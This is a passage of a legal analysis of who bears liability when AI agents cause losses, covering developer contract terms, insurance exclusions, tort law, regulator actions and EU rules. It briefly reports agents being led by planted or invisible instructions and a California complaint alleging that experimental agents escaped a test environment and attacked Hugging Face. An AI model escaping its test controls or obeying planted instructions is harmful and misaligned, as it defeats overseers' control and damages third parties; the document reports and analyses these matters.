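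- Neither party counts as the contract's author. Courts often interpret an unclear term against the company that wrote it, which could have helped the insurer with the usage policy's ambiguities, such as whether paying a claim minus the deductible is payment "in full". This clause takes that advantage away.

A customer should therefore treat the usage policy as a minimum, whatever a guide or an engineer recommends. If Anthropic thinks the insurer can skip a required review, the insurer should get that exception in writing, signed by both sides.

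### How OpenAI's terms differ

OpenAI's current Services Agreement took effect on January 1, 2026. Passages in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) show that OpenAI, like Anthropic, generally excludes liability for indirect losses. The May 2025 version caps liability for other losses at 12 months' fees, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) confirms that the current agreement keeps those exceptions. The table compares Anthropic's terms with the May 2025 text.

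| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | None | The services will match their documentation in all material respects |
| Losses from gross negligence | Capped, with lost profits excluded | No cap, and lost profits can count |
| Developer's indemnity | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims related to its data or to breaking the usage policy | Claims related to breaking the agreement, to inputs and outputs, or to any application it builds |
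| Exclusion for the developer's own fault | Fraud, wilful misconduct, illegality and breach | None in the indemnity clause |

If OpenAI had been grossly negligent, the company in the worked example could in principle recover the whole $4 million. But gross negligence would be very hard to prove, and merely omitting a control from a guide would probably not qualify.

The promise about documentation gives OpenAI's guides a little more legal weight than Anthropic's. OpenAI defines documentation to include what it makes publicly available, so a public guide might count. Its guide for executives states that guardrails "ensure safe use of agents", so a customer that lost money to a planted instruction could argue that the service didn't match its description. But the promise covers how the service performs, so bad advice about when to stop human review probably wouldn't break it. Even if it did,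 the cap would normally apply.

OpenAI's terms are harsher on customers that build their own agents. The insurer would have to indemnify OpenAI for any third-party claim related to its claims agent, even if it had obeyed every rule. If it had followed the engineers' guide and stopped reviewing refusals once its confidence grew, it would also owe the indemnity for breaking the usage policies.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also drops a reminder about human review. The older *Business Terms* told customers to evaluate outputs "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". The omission changes little legally, because customers are still responsible for evaluating outputs and the usage policies still require review of high-stakes decisions. But a buyer who reads only the main agreement won't see the advice.

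OpenAI's Service Terms of November 13, 2026 add rules for particular products. Users of dots, OpenAI's personal agents, decide what access and authority to give them and are responsible for overseeing them and for their actions. If a dot buys the wrong thing, the user must raise the error with the bank or payment provider.

A business customer can lose OpenAI's intellectual property indemnity for outputs merely by not using a relevant safety feature, so customers have a financial reason to leave protections on. But the rule applies only to intellectual property claims, and there is no equivalent for an insurer that leaves payment approvals switched on.

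Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI offers no indemnity for beta products, which are early versions released for testing, and disclaims all liability for them. It also warns that they haven't been through the same security measures and audits as finished products. A company that adopts a new agent feature in beta may therefore have almost no claim against OpenAI if the feature fails.

### Selling to hospitals

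OpenAI's promotion of its healthcare business diverges from its terms. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Treats Healthcare With New ChatGPT for Clinicians*, OpenAI presented ChatGPT for Healthcare as fitting into a health system's existing work, automating documentation and standardising how care is delivered. OpenAI also published a test of AI models that covers consultations about care. Yet OpenAI states in its Service Terms that it doesn't intend customers to use its services to diagnose or treat health conditions.

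Careful users, at least, can reconcile the two. A doctor can use ChatGPT for Healthcare to find research and draft notes while making the diagnosis herself. OpenAI tells users to verify the product's information, not to rely mainly on its output for decisions about a patient, and not to use it on medical images or heart traces.

But a consultation about a patient's care is very close to diagnosis or treatment, and a hospital could easily assume that OpenAI stands behind that use. If a doctor followed a wrong suggestion, the hospital would cite the promotion and OpenAI would cite the clause. OpenAI would have the advantage because its agreement replaces earlier written and oral communications. According to ConductAtlas (2026), the agreement also covers ChatGPT for Clinicians. OpenAI similarly sells ChatGPT for Financial Services while describing its output as "for informational purposes only".

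Healthcare customers that process patient data sign an addendum that gives them a higher cap for some losses. The November 2024 version limits OpenAI's liability under the addendum to $1 million or three times annual fees, whichever is greater. For a customer paying $300,000 a year, this raises the cap from $300,000 to $1 million. In return, the customer must test the services for accuracy in its own work and let only qualified staff use them for healthcare. OpenAI still disclaims responsibility for diagnoses and for processing claims, so the higher cap matters mostly when patient data leaks.

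### What larger customers negotiate

Large customers can often negotiate better than standard terms, but they seldom remove the cap on the vendor's liability. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) analyzed 289 negotiated IT contracts, using data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. Almost 93% capped the vendor's liability, though more than half of customers' own standard forms had no cap. The most common cap was 12 months' fees, in 39% of cases, while about 30% set a defined higher amount.

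Customers did better at negotiating exceptions to the cap. More than three-quarters of the negotiated contracts exempted some claims from it, and about a third had a second, usually higher cap for particular risks such as data breaches. Lost profits were much harder to recover, because more than 94% of the contracts limited the types of damages and nearly all of those excluded indirect losses.

The company in the worked example would therefore bear most of its loss even after a typical success. If it had doubled its cap to two years' fees, it could recover $600,000, or 15% of its loss. The figures are also from 2022 and cover low-risk deals that didn't specifically involve AI, so they are only a rough guide to what the buyer of an AI agent can get today.

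TermScout's data suggest that AI vendors' contracts protect buyers less than online software contracts generally do. Mack reports in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* that 88% of the AI vendors sampled capped their own liability, compared with 81% of online software vendors generally. Only 17% promised that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% for online software, and only a third offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. On these measures, OpenAI's standard terms are better for buyers than most AI vendors', and Anthropic's are better than most on the indemnity.

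The US government has obtained better terms. In the version of the agreement approved for federal buyers in April 2026, OpenAI removed the customer's promise to indemnify it, along with the cap on its own liability for fraud and for deaths or injuries caused by its negligence. It also gave up its right to suspend a customer just for breaking its policies. The government still accepted a cap of 12 months' fees for ordinary losses. OpenAI's concessions partly reflect legal limits on what federal agencies can agree to, especially open-ended promises to pay, so a private company shouldn't expect the same terms.

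### Whether insurance covers the rest

The company in the worked example would still have lost $3.7 million after recovering the maximum from Anthropic, and it is increasingly doubtful that its insurance would pay. In August 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

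Many other policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on research that found a divided market with no clear standard. A policy that doesn't mention AI is better for the customer than one that excludes it, because the customer can argue that an agent's mistake is an ordinary business error. But the insurer can dispute this, and *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) points out that conventional policies were never designed for agents. A cyber policy may also be a poor fit for an agent's mistake if it requires an attack.

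A broad exclusion could remove far more cover than a customer expects. If a policy excludes any loss arising out of AI, it might not cover the loss when a claims handler reads an AI summary and wrongly refuses a claim, even though a person made the decision. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions and notes that companies already use AI for everyday work such as drafting marketing material and screening job applicants. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Doyle has an interest in the matter, but he is probably right, because it is becoming hard to name a business loss in which AI played no part.

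Companies can buy separate AI insurance, but most haven't, according to Erin Kenneally, whom Hinton (2026) interviewed for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*. She says insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company aims to supply the evidence insurers need to price AI risks, so she benefits if customers worry about the gap in coverage. Any company that runs an agent would still be wise to ask its insurer, in writing, whether its policies cover the agent's mistakes.

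The exclusions also deprive customers of a useful adviser, because an insurer that excludes AI losses altogether has no reason to ask about safety controls. An insurer that had to pay for a $4 million error would want human approval, restricted permissions and a way to undo actions, and it could charge less to customers that had them. It would have a financial interest in these controls even where the developer did not.

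### Why developers cap their liability

The best argument for caps is that the supplier of a general-purpose model can't set a price for every use. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers, each paying $300,000 a year. Of these, 900 use the model to draft documents and have expected losses of $1,000 a year each. The other 100 run agents with a 5% chance of causing a $4 million loss, so their expected losses are $200,000 each.

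If the developer accepted full liability and couldn't tell low-risk customers from high-risk ones, it would have to charge every customer another $20,900. The 900 low-risk customers would each get $1,000 of protection for that price, and many would move to a rival with a cap. If they all left, the remaining 100 would each have to pay an extra $200,000. A cap keeps the basic price low and leaves each customer to manage the risks of its own use, which it understands better than the developer does. It also preserves the customer's financial reason to take care, which full compensation would remove in Shavell's model.

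Mack reports a related argument from vendors, who say that AI's outputs vary too much for rigid warranties about performance. Mack suggests warranties that vary with the complexity of the task, or warranties backed by insurance. For example, an insurer might accept a promise that the model reads at least 99% of dates correctly on an agreed set of forms. A developer could test this before signing.

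These arguments work well for a customer that buys access online and tells the developer nothing about its use. They are weaker when a developer's engineer has spent months designing the customer's agent, or when the developer charges for each claim the agent completes. In both cases, the developer knows the use and can price it. The healthcare addendum shows that OpenAI will accept more liability for a risk it can define. The difficulty of pricing unknown uses also doesn't explain why Anthropic's cap should cover gross negligence.

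A second, higher cap for the developer's own advice would address this without making the developer pay for every mistake. It would apply when the developer had recommended in writing that the customer drop a control, and that control would have prevented the loss. In the earlier example, advice against a control was worth following only if the developer bore at least a third of the harm. For the insurer's $10 million fraud, that would require a cap of about $3.3 million, or a little over three years' fees. A developer that was confident in its advice should find this fairly cheap to offer, and if it refused, the insurer would have some reason to trust the recommendation less.

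## Where the law puts liability

If an insurer refuses a valid claim, the liability cap in the AI developer's terms doesn't bind the claimant, because she never agreed to them. The general law determines what she can recover and from whom. Courts in America and Europe readily compensate people who have no contract with the defendant for injuries and damaged property, but are much more reluctant when those people have only lost money, which is usually the harm from a wrongful refusal.

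### Why people sue the deployer first

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, didn't allow refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

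The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless in making the statement, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

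The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and whoever supplied the chatbot was not a party to the case. But the reasoning would apply easily to the insurer. If its agent told a driver that she had 60 days to report an accident when her policy allowed 30, the insurer would have trouble relying on the shorter deadline.

A claimant with a wrongly refused claim has an even simpler case, because her policy is a contract. She has to show that it covered the loss, that she met its conditions and that the insurer didn't pay. She needn't explain why a model misread her date, or even know that the insurer used one. Courts in many American states also award extra damages for bad faith, typically where an insurer had no reasonable basis for refusing and knew this or recklessly ignored it. A record of handlers approving 60 refusals an hour would count against the insurer.

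In a similar dispute, patients' families sued UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, alleging that it used an algorithm in place of doctors' judgment to cut off care. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let them pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, and dismissed their other claims. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

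A driver hit by another driver has no contract with his insurer. In many states she has to sue him and can't complain directly about how the insurer handled the claim.

In California, neither the insurer nor the developer can defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Since January 2026, state law has barred that defense for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else caused it.

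The deployer isn't always the defendant, however. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the company that supplied employers with screening software, not the employers. Blycha and colleagues correctly note that the July 2024 order only allowed the claim to proceed, although *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) says the company was held liable. The applicant argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had delegated part of the hiring decision to its software. That argument relies on American discrimination laws, which cover employers' agents, so it wouldn't carry over directly to a refused car claim. It also fits a software firm that sells a finished claims product better than it fits the company that trained the model. Hilbert acknowledges that it is unclear how far agency law extends to the developer.

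### How a claim can reach the developer

To win a negligence claim against the developer, a claimant must prove that it owed her a duty, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. American courts often judge reasonable care by Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, which requires a precaution when it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that loss. This is essentially the comparison of *c* with *e* × *d* × *h* used earlier to decide whether a control was worth having.

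Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can foresee an AI model's mistakes. Reed and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst that many, perhaps most, of these errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. Blycha and colleagues reply that the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Their answer is more convincing for the misread dates, because a developer that has measured an error rate of one in two hundred knows the model will misread some dates, even though nobody can predict which ones.

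Duty is a harder obstacle. In 2019 California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover purely financial losses from the gas company in negligence, even though the leak had driven their customers out of the neighbourhood. A claimant who is $5,000 short has also suffered a purely financial loss. Courts make exceptions where the defendant and the victim have a special relationship, for example because the defendant was doing work intended to affect that person. A developer that only sells general access to a model has no such relationship with the claimant. The relationship is closer if the developer helped design an agent to decide her claim, though a court could still find it too remote.

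Product liability law offers two other routes. For a defective design, most states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. The behaviour of competing products can be good evidence that such a design was available. For example, three rival assistants didn't follow invisible instructions that Gemini followed, which made this much easier to argue.

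A claimant alleging failure to warn must show that the developer knew or should have known of a danger, that a reasonable warning would have reduced it, and that the missing warning caused the harm. If the developer never told the insurer about the misread dates, the claimant would have to persuade a court that the insurer would have added a check if it had known. That would be difficult if the insurer had ignored every other warning it received.

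Courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods, but they are extending it to software. According to Hilbert, most courts examine individual features, and at least one has treated an entire chatbot as a product. In that case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but in May 2025 the judge said she was "not prepared" to hold that they were "at this stage". The parties later settled, so the case produced no final ruling.

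Like negligence, product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. A pedestrian struck by the drone that photographs hail damage could plausibly sue the drone's maker and the model's developer, but the refused claimant could probably sue only the insurer.

### When the buyer already knew

A developer can also argue that its customer was experienced enough to understand the danger. California courts recognise a sophisticated-user defence, under which a supplier needn't warn people about a risk they already know about, or should know about because of their training. A related rule protects a supplier that sells through a knowledgeable intermediary. The supplier must have warned the intermediary or known it understood the danger, and must have actually and reasonably relied on it to protect the people further down the chain. Drug makers use a version of this rule when they warn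 doctors instead of patients.

The insurer knows that language models make mistakes, but it may not know that this model misreads one handwritten date in two hundred. The defence should be strong against a complaint about errors in general but weak where the developer withheld a specific failure rate.

The requirement of reasonable reliance also matters when a developer's engineers work inside a customer's business. A developer that sells access online can reasonably assume that an insurer will follow the usage policy and review its refusals. That assumption is no longer reasonable if the developer's engineer has watched the insurer work for six months without any reviewers.

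The component-supplier rule gives the developer more protection. The maker of a sound component isn't usually liable because someone else built it into a dangerous product. A company that sells ordinary steel doesn't answer for a badly designed ladder, and a developer can argue that a general-purpose model is the steel in this comparison. Under the American Law Institute's influential summary of product liability law, the supplier becomes liable in either of two situations:

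- The component itself was defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in building the component into the finished product, and this integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

Technical advice alone does not amount to substantial participation. A developer therefore keeps its protection when it publishes a guide to building agents, and would also keep it after a few support calls with a customer. But a forward deployed engineer who chooses the agent's tools, writes its instructions and decides where people approve its actions does much more than give advice. The more a developer helps a customer build, the more the law treats the finished agent as partly the developer's own product.

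### When advice itself creates liability

Four other rules apply to what a developer tells its customers and what it agrees to do for them.

| Rule | What someone has to prove | Main kind of harm covered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | A careless false statement, made in business to guide someone who justifiably relied on it | The listener's financial loss | An engineer understates the agent's error rate |
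| Overpromotion | Promotion that led an intermediary to disregard a warning | Physical injury | A hospital trusts the sales pitch over the terms |
| Assumed duty | Careless performance of a service that the provider should have known others' safety depended on | Physical injury and property damage | An engineer builds a faulty stop control for the drone |
| Deceptive practice | A claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important | Varies; regulators can seek orders and sometimes money | A developer advertises an accuracy rate it can't support |

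Negligent misrepresentation is the most useful legal claim for the insurer because it covers financial loss. Suppose an engineer says the agent wrongly refuses 0.2% of claims, when a test she should have checked put the figure at 2%. Each $10 review then appears to prevent only $6 of expected harm, rather than the $60 implied by the test, so the insurer stops reviewing.

A negligent misrepresentation must usually be a statement of fact. An error rate is a fact, but "you can stop once you trust it" is closer to an opinion. California courts generally don't treat silence as a negligent misrepresentation, so it is hard to sue over a control the advice left out, although omission is one of the most common ways for advice to go wrong. The developer would also argue that the insurer couldn't justifiably rely on an engineer's remark when the usage policy required review.

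Over 10,000 refusals, the missing reviewers would have caught 120 wrongful ones, worth $600,000 to the claimants, but the insurer's own loss may be smaller. If the claimants later recover that money, the insurer can't easily claim it from the developer, because it owed them the money from the start. It could claim mainly for legal costs, interest and penalties. If bad advice about invoices had instead let a fraudster take $10 million, the whole sum would be a loss, although the contract would still cap what the insurer could recover.

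The claimants could rarely use this rule, because it generally protects the people the speaker intended to guide, and the engineer was talking to the insurer.

The rule on overpromotion comes from drug cases. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), the manufacturer of an antibiotic that could cause a fatal blood disorder had printed warnings, but there was evidence that its advertising and sales representatives had played down the danger. California's Supreme Court found enough evidence to hold the manufacturer liable even though the prescribing doctor had also been careless, because his carelessness was a foreseeable result of the promotion.

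This closely resembles an engineer telling the insurer that nobody follows the rule on human review. The usage policy is the printed warning, the engineer is the sales representative and the insurer is the doctor. But a court would have to extend the rule about medicines to software, and a claimant who had lost only money would still face the usual obstacle. A patient would have a better case. If a hospital let ChatGPT for Healthcare guide a treatment decision because OpenAI had promoted it for clinical work, and the patient was injured, the clause disclaiming diagnosis and treatment might protect OpenAI less against the patient than against the hospital.

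Under the rule on assumed duties, people who agree to do something for another's protection must do it with reasonable care. They may be liable to a stranger if their carelessness made the danger worse, if they had taken over a duty that the customer owed, or if someone relied on the work. If an engineer agreed to build the drone's emergency stop, the developer could be liable to an injured pedestrian. The rule probably wouldn't apply if the engineer only said that an emergency stop would be wise.

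These rules give developers a mixed incentive. An engineer who takes on more safety work creates more legal exposure for her employer, so a cautious legal department might tell her to say less and leave the controls to the customer. Customers who can't design the controls themselves would be worse off. The law requires only reasonable care, which is meant to limit this effect. A developer should not be liable if its engineer designs a sensible control that fails anyway.

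### What the Federal Trade Commission is investigating

Under American federal law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about a material point, meaning one that would probably affect their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

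The FTC has used these powers against inflated claims about AI. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was 53% accurate in independent testing. A developer that overstated how reliably its agent resisted planted instructions could face a similar complaint, although the FTC would have to show that the business customers who heard the claim deserved the same protection as consumers. It has often protected small businesses in this way, but the case for protecting a large insurer with its own lawyers is less clear.

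On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Citing an unnamed person familiar with the investigation, Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages, and that the FTC sought information about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* also covers the demands. On October 26, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

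The request for marketing materials is the most relevant to deployment advice, because the FTC could compare what the companies promised with what they knew. But the agency sends such demands to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue, and it has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law in this inquiry. The incidents that prompted the inquiry mostly involved unreleased models, not customers' agents.

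### What California alleges against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The case, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, concerns experimental OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that its statements about safeguards misled customers and the public.

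OpenAI accepts some of the facts. In August it acknowledged that its models had bypassed controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also said the incident hadn't affected its customers' data and that it was isolating its tests more strictly. Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The state claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

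The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation.

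The penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted one violation by each of the two named defendants for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million Californians who read a misleading statement, the total would be $5 billion.

None of these allegations has been proved, and the court has not yet ruled on whether the legal theories are sound. The case is about OpenAI's own testing, so even a complete victory for the state would do little to settle who pays when a customer's agent refuses a valid claim. The allegation of misleading statements could matter more, because if the court decides that general assurances about monitoring and safeguards can deceive business customers, developers would have to be more careful about making similar ones in their sales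 material.

Florida's earlier lawsuit is a more direct test of whether ordinary tort law applies to a developer. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026 over ChatGPT. The claims include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and deceptive practices, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a Florida court accepted that strict liability applies to a model's answers, private claimants could cite the ruling even though a state brought the case.

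### What European law requires now, and what it has postponed

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply or use AI, but most of its detailed rules on harmful decisions do not apply yet.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models must inform firms that build on them | August 2, 2025 for new models; August 2, 2027 for older ones |
| The revised Product Liability Directive | December 9, 2026, for products placed on the market after that date |
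| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as machinery | August 2, 2028 |

The dates for high-risk systems reflect a delay that EU governments approved in June 2026, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. The original date for most of these systems was August 2026.

The duty to inform other firms is already in force. A developer must give businesses that build its model into their own AI systems enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. The insurer could rely on this duty if it built its own claims agent in Europe. However, the Act's minimum list for this documentation is mostly basic facts, such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy and the formats it accepts, and doesn't include error rates. A developer could cover every item without disclosing the misread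 dates, although it would then have trouble showing that the insurer had a good understanding of the model's limitations.

Once the high-risk rules apply, a deployer will have to follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It will also have to monitor the system, and if a serious risk appears, suspend it and tell the provider. The provider will have to state the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures in the instructions. These duties will give written advice much more legal weight than it has under the American contracts. If a provider left out a necessary control, a regulator could find the omission in the instructions.

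But the insurer's agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, or that set prices and assess risk for life and health insurance, but not those that handle car insurance claims. Anthropic's usage policy therefore requires a reviewer for refusals where the AI Act does not.

A deployer also takes over a provider's legal role if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If the insurer adapted its claims agent to price health insurance, it would become the provider and have to assess the system, document it and manage its risks. The developer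 would have to give the insurer information to help it do this, unless the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

This switch reasonably puts responsibility on the company that chose the new use. But it also gives a developer a reason to prohibit high-risk uses in its terms and leave customers who ignore the prohibition without help. Customers with risky uses, who need the developer's help most, could be the least entitled to it.

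Regulators enforce the AI Act with orders and fines, so a refused claimant can't use it to recover her $5,000. EU data protection law helps her more directly, because it generally lets a person ask for human review of a fully automated decision that seriously affects her. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By similar reasoning, the rule might still apply to the insurer if a handler approves whatever the agent suggests in its summary.

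### The revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive provides compensation, but not for every kind of harm. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's own machine or over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

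A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after sale, as Blycha and colleagues note. They must also consider the product's instructions and presentation, which makes some deployment advice relevant. A warning can't make an otherwise unsafe product safe, so a developer couldn't avoid liability just by publishing a list of dangers.

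The directive also helps claimants who can't inspect a model. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume them.

Suppose the insurer's drone injures a pedestrian in Lyon because the model estimated a distance incorrectly. The pedestrian could claim against the drone's manufacturer, and also against the developer if the manufacturer had built the model into the drone and the model was defective. The developer would not be liable if the defect was due entirely to the drone's design or to instructions the manufacturer gave the developer. Anyone who later substantially modified the drone outside the manufacturer's control and put it back on the market could also be liable as a manufacturer.

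No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. If the manufacturer had agreed with the developer to cap liability at a year's fees, the cap would not bind the pedestrian. It might still affect how the two companies divided the compensation.

The refused claimant gets nothing under the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It compensates only people, not companies, and excludes property and data used for professional purposes. The $10 million fraud and the corrupted business orders in the earlier example would both fall outside it.

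The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases under national law. It could have helped claimants recover some of these financial losses. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Why the American frontier laws say little about refused claims

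California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. California's, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and requires annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first among the states.

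These laws deal mainly with catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The insurer's $10 million fraud is 1% of that $1 billion. Wrongful refusals at $5,000 each would total $1 billion only if there were 200,000 of them, and even then they would be neither property damage nor a single incident.

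California's law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could apply to a developer that misled the public about whether its model could help build a biological weapon, but it would not apply to one that told the insurer there was no need to check refusals. The state's attorney general enforces the law, which doesn't give a harmed customer or claimant a way to collect damages.

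*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why laws of this kind tend to miss ordinary harm. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants, and these uses have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. A rule that applies to the model is therefore "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues recommend regulating particular uses and their effects instead.

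That criticism is less damaging to laws about catastrophes, because dangerous cyber or biological abilities belong to the model and a developer can test for them before anyone deploys it. It would be unfair to criticise the frontier laws for not doing something lawmakers didn't design them to do. The frameworks and audits could also help customers indirectly, if an auditor found that a developer's internal controls were poor.

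### Proposals to move liability

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would move developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models. In return, developers would have to publish information about how the models work and where they fail.

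The main argument for putting more liability on the developer is that a developer that pays for more of the harm has more reason to recommend good controls. The developer is also the only party that can repair the model. Opponents reply that the developer can't price the risk of every use, which is also an argument for capping liability. They add that it might refuse to serve hospitals and insurers, including those where AI would make fewer mistakes than tired staff.

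Supporters of conditional protection can point out that deployment guides lack failure rates. A developer that fears lawsuits may prefer not to put its model's weaknesses in writing, and protection would give it a reason to disclose them. But a doctor who knows that a model is wrong 2% of the time still can't tell which answers are wrong. If the developer is protected and the doctor acted reasonably, an injured patient may have nobody to sue. Disclosure seems enough to justify protecting the developer from claims about a risk that the user could manage, but not from claims about a defect that only the developer could fix.

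Another proposal would make deployers strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody proved they were careless. Blycha and colleagues call this "a live legal question" and warn that the risk would discourage companies from using agents unless they could manage and insure it. They have an interest in this argument because they propose a registry that links every agent to a legally responsible person, but the warning is reasonable when insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies. Strict liability would matter less for refused insurance claims, because an insurer already has to pay a valid claim whether or not it was careless.

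Reed and colleagues want regulators to keep the regulated business that deploys a model primarily responsible, but also to hold developers and other suppliers responsible according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. An insurance regulator could then ask the developer about misread dates instead of relying on the insurer to find out. Microsoft helped fund the research, though the proposal would add to the duties of companies like it. The drawback is that developers would have to deal with regulators in every industry that uses their models.

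Hilbert proposes something similar for the courts. A developer chooses what a model learns to do, and a deployer chooses where to use it and with which safeguards. Courts would trace these choices and give each company a share of the liability according to how specific its choices were and how foreseeable the harm was. Advice from a developer's engineer to drop a particular control for a particular insurer would rank high on both counts, while a general guide would rank much lower. The approach suits liability for advice well, but it doesn't set the size of each share. Hilbert lists dividing liability among many companies as one of four gaps that need reform, along with proving fault inside an opaque model.

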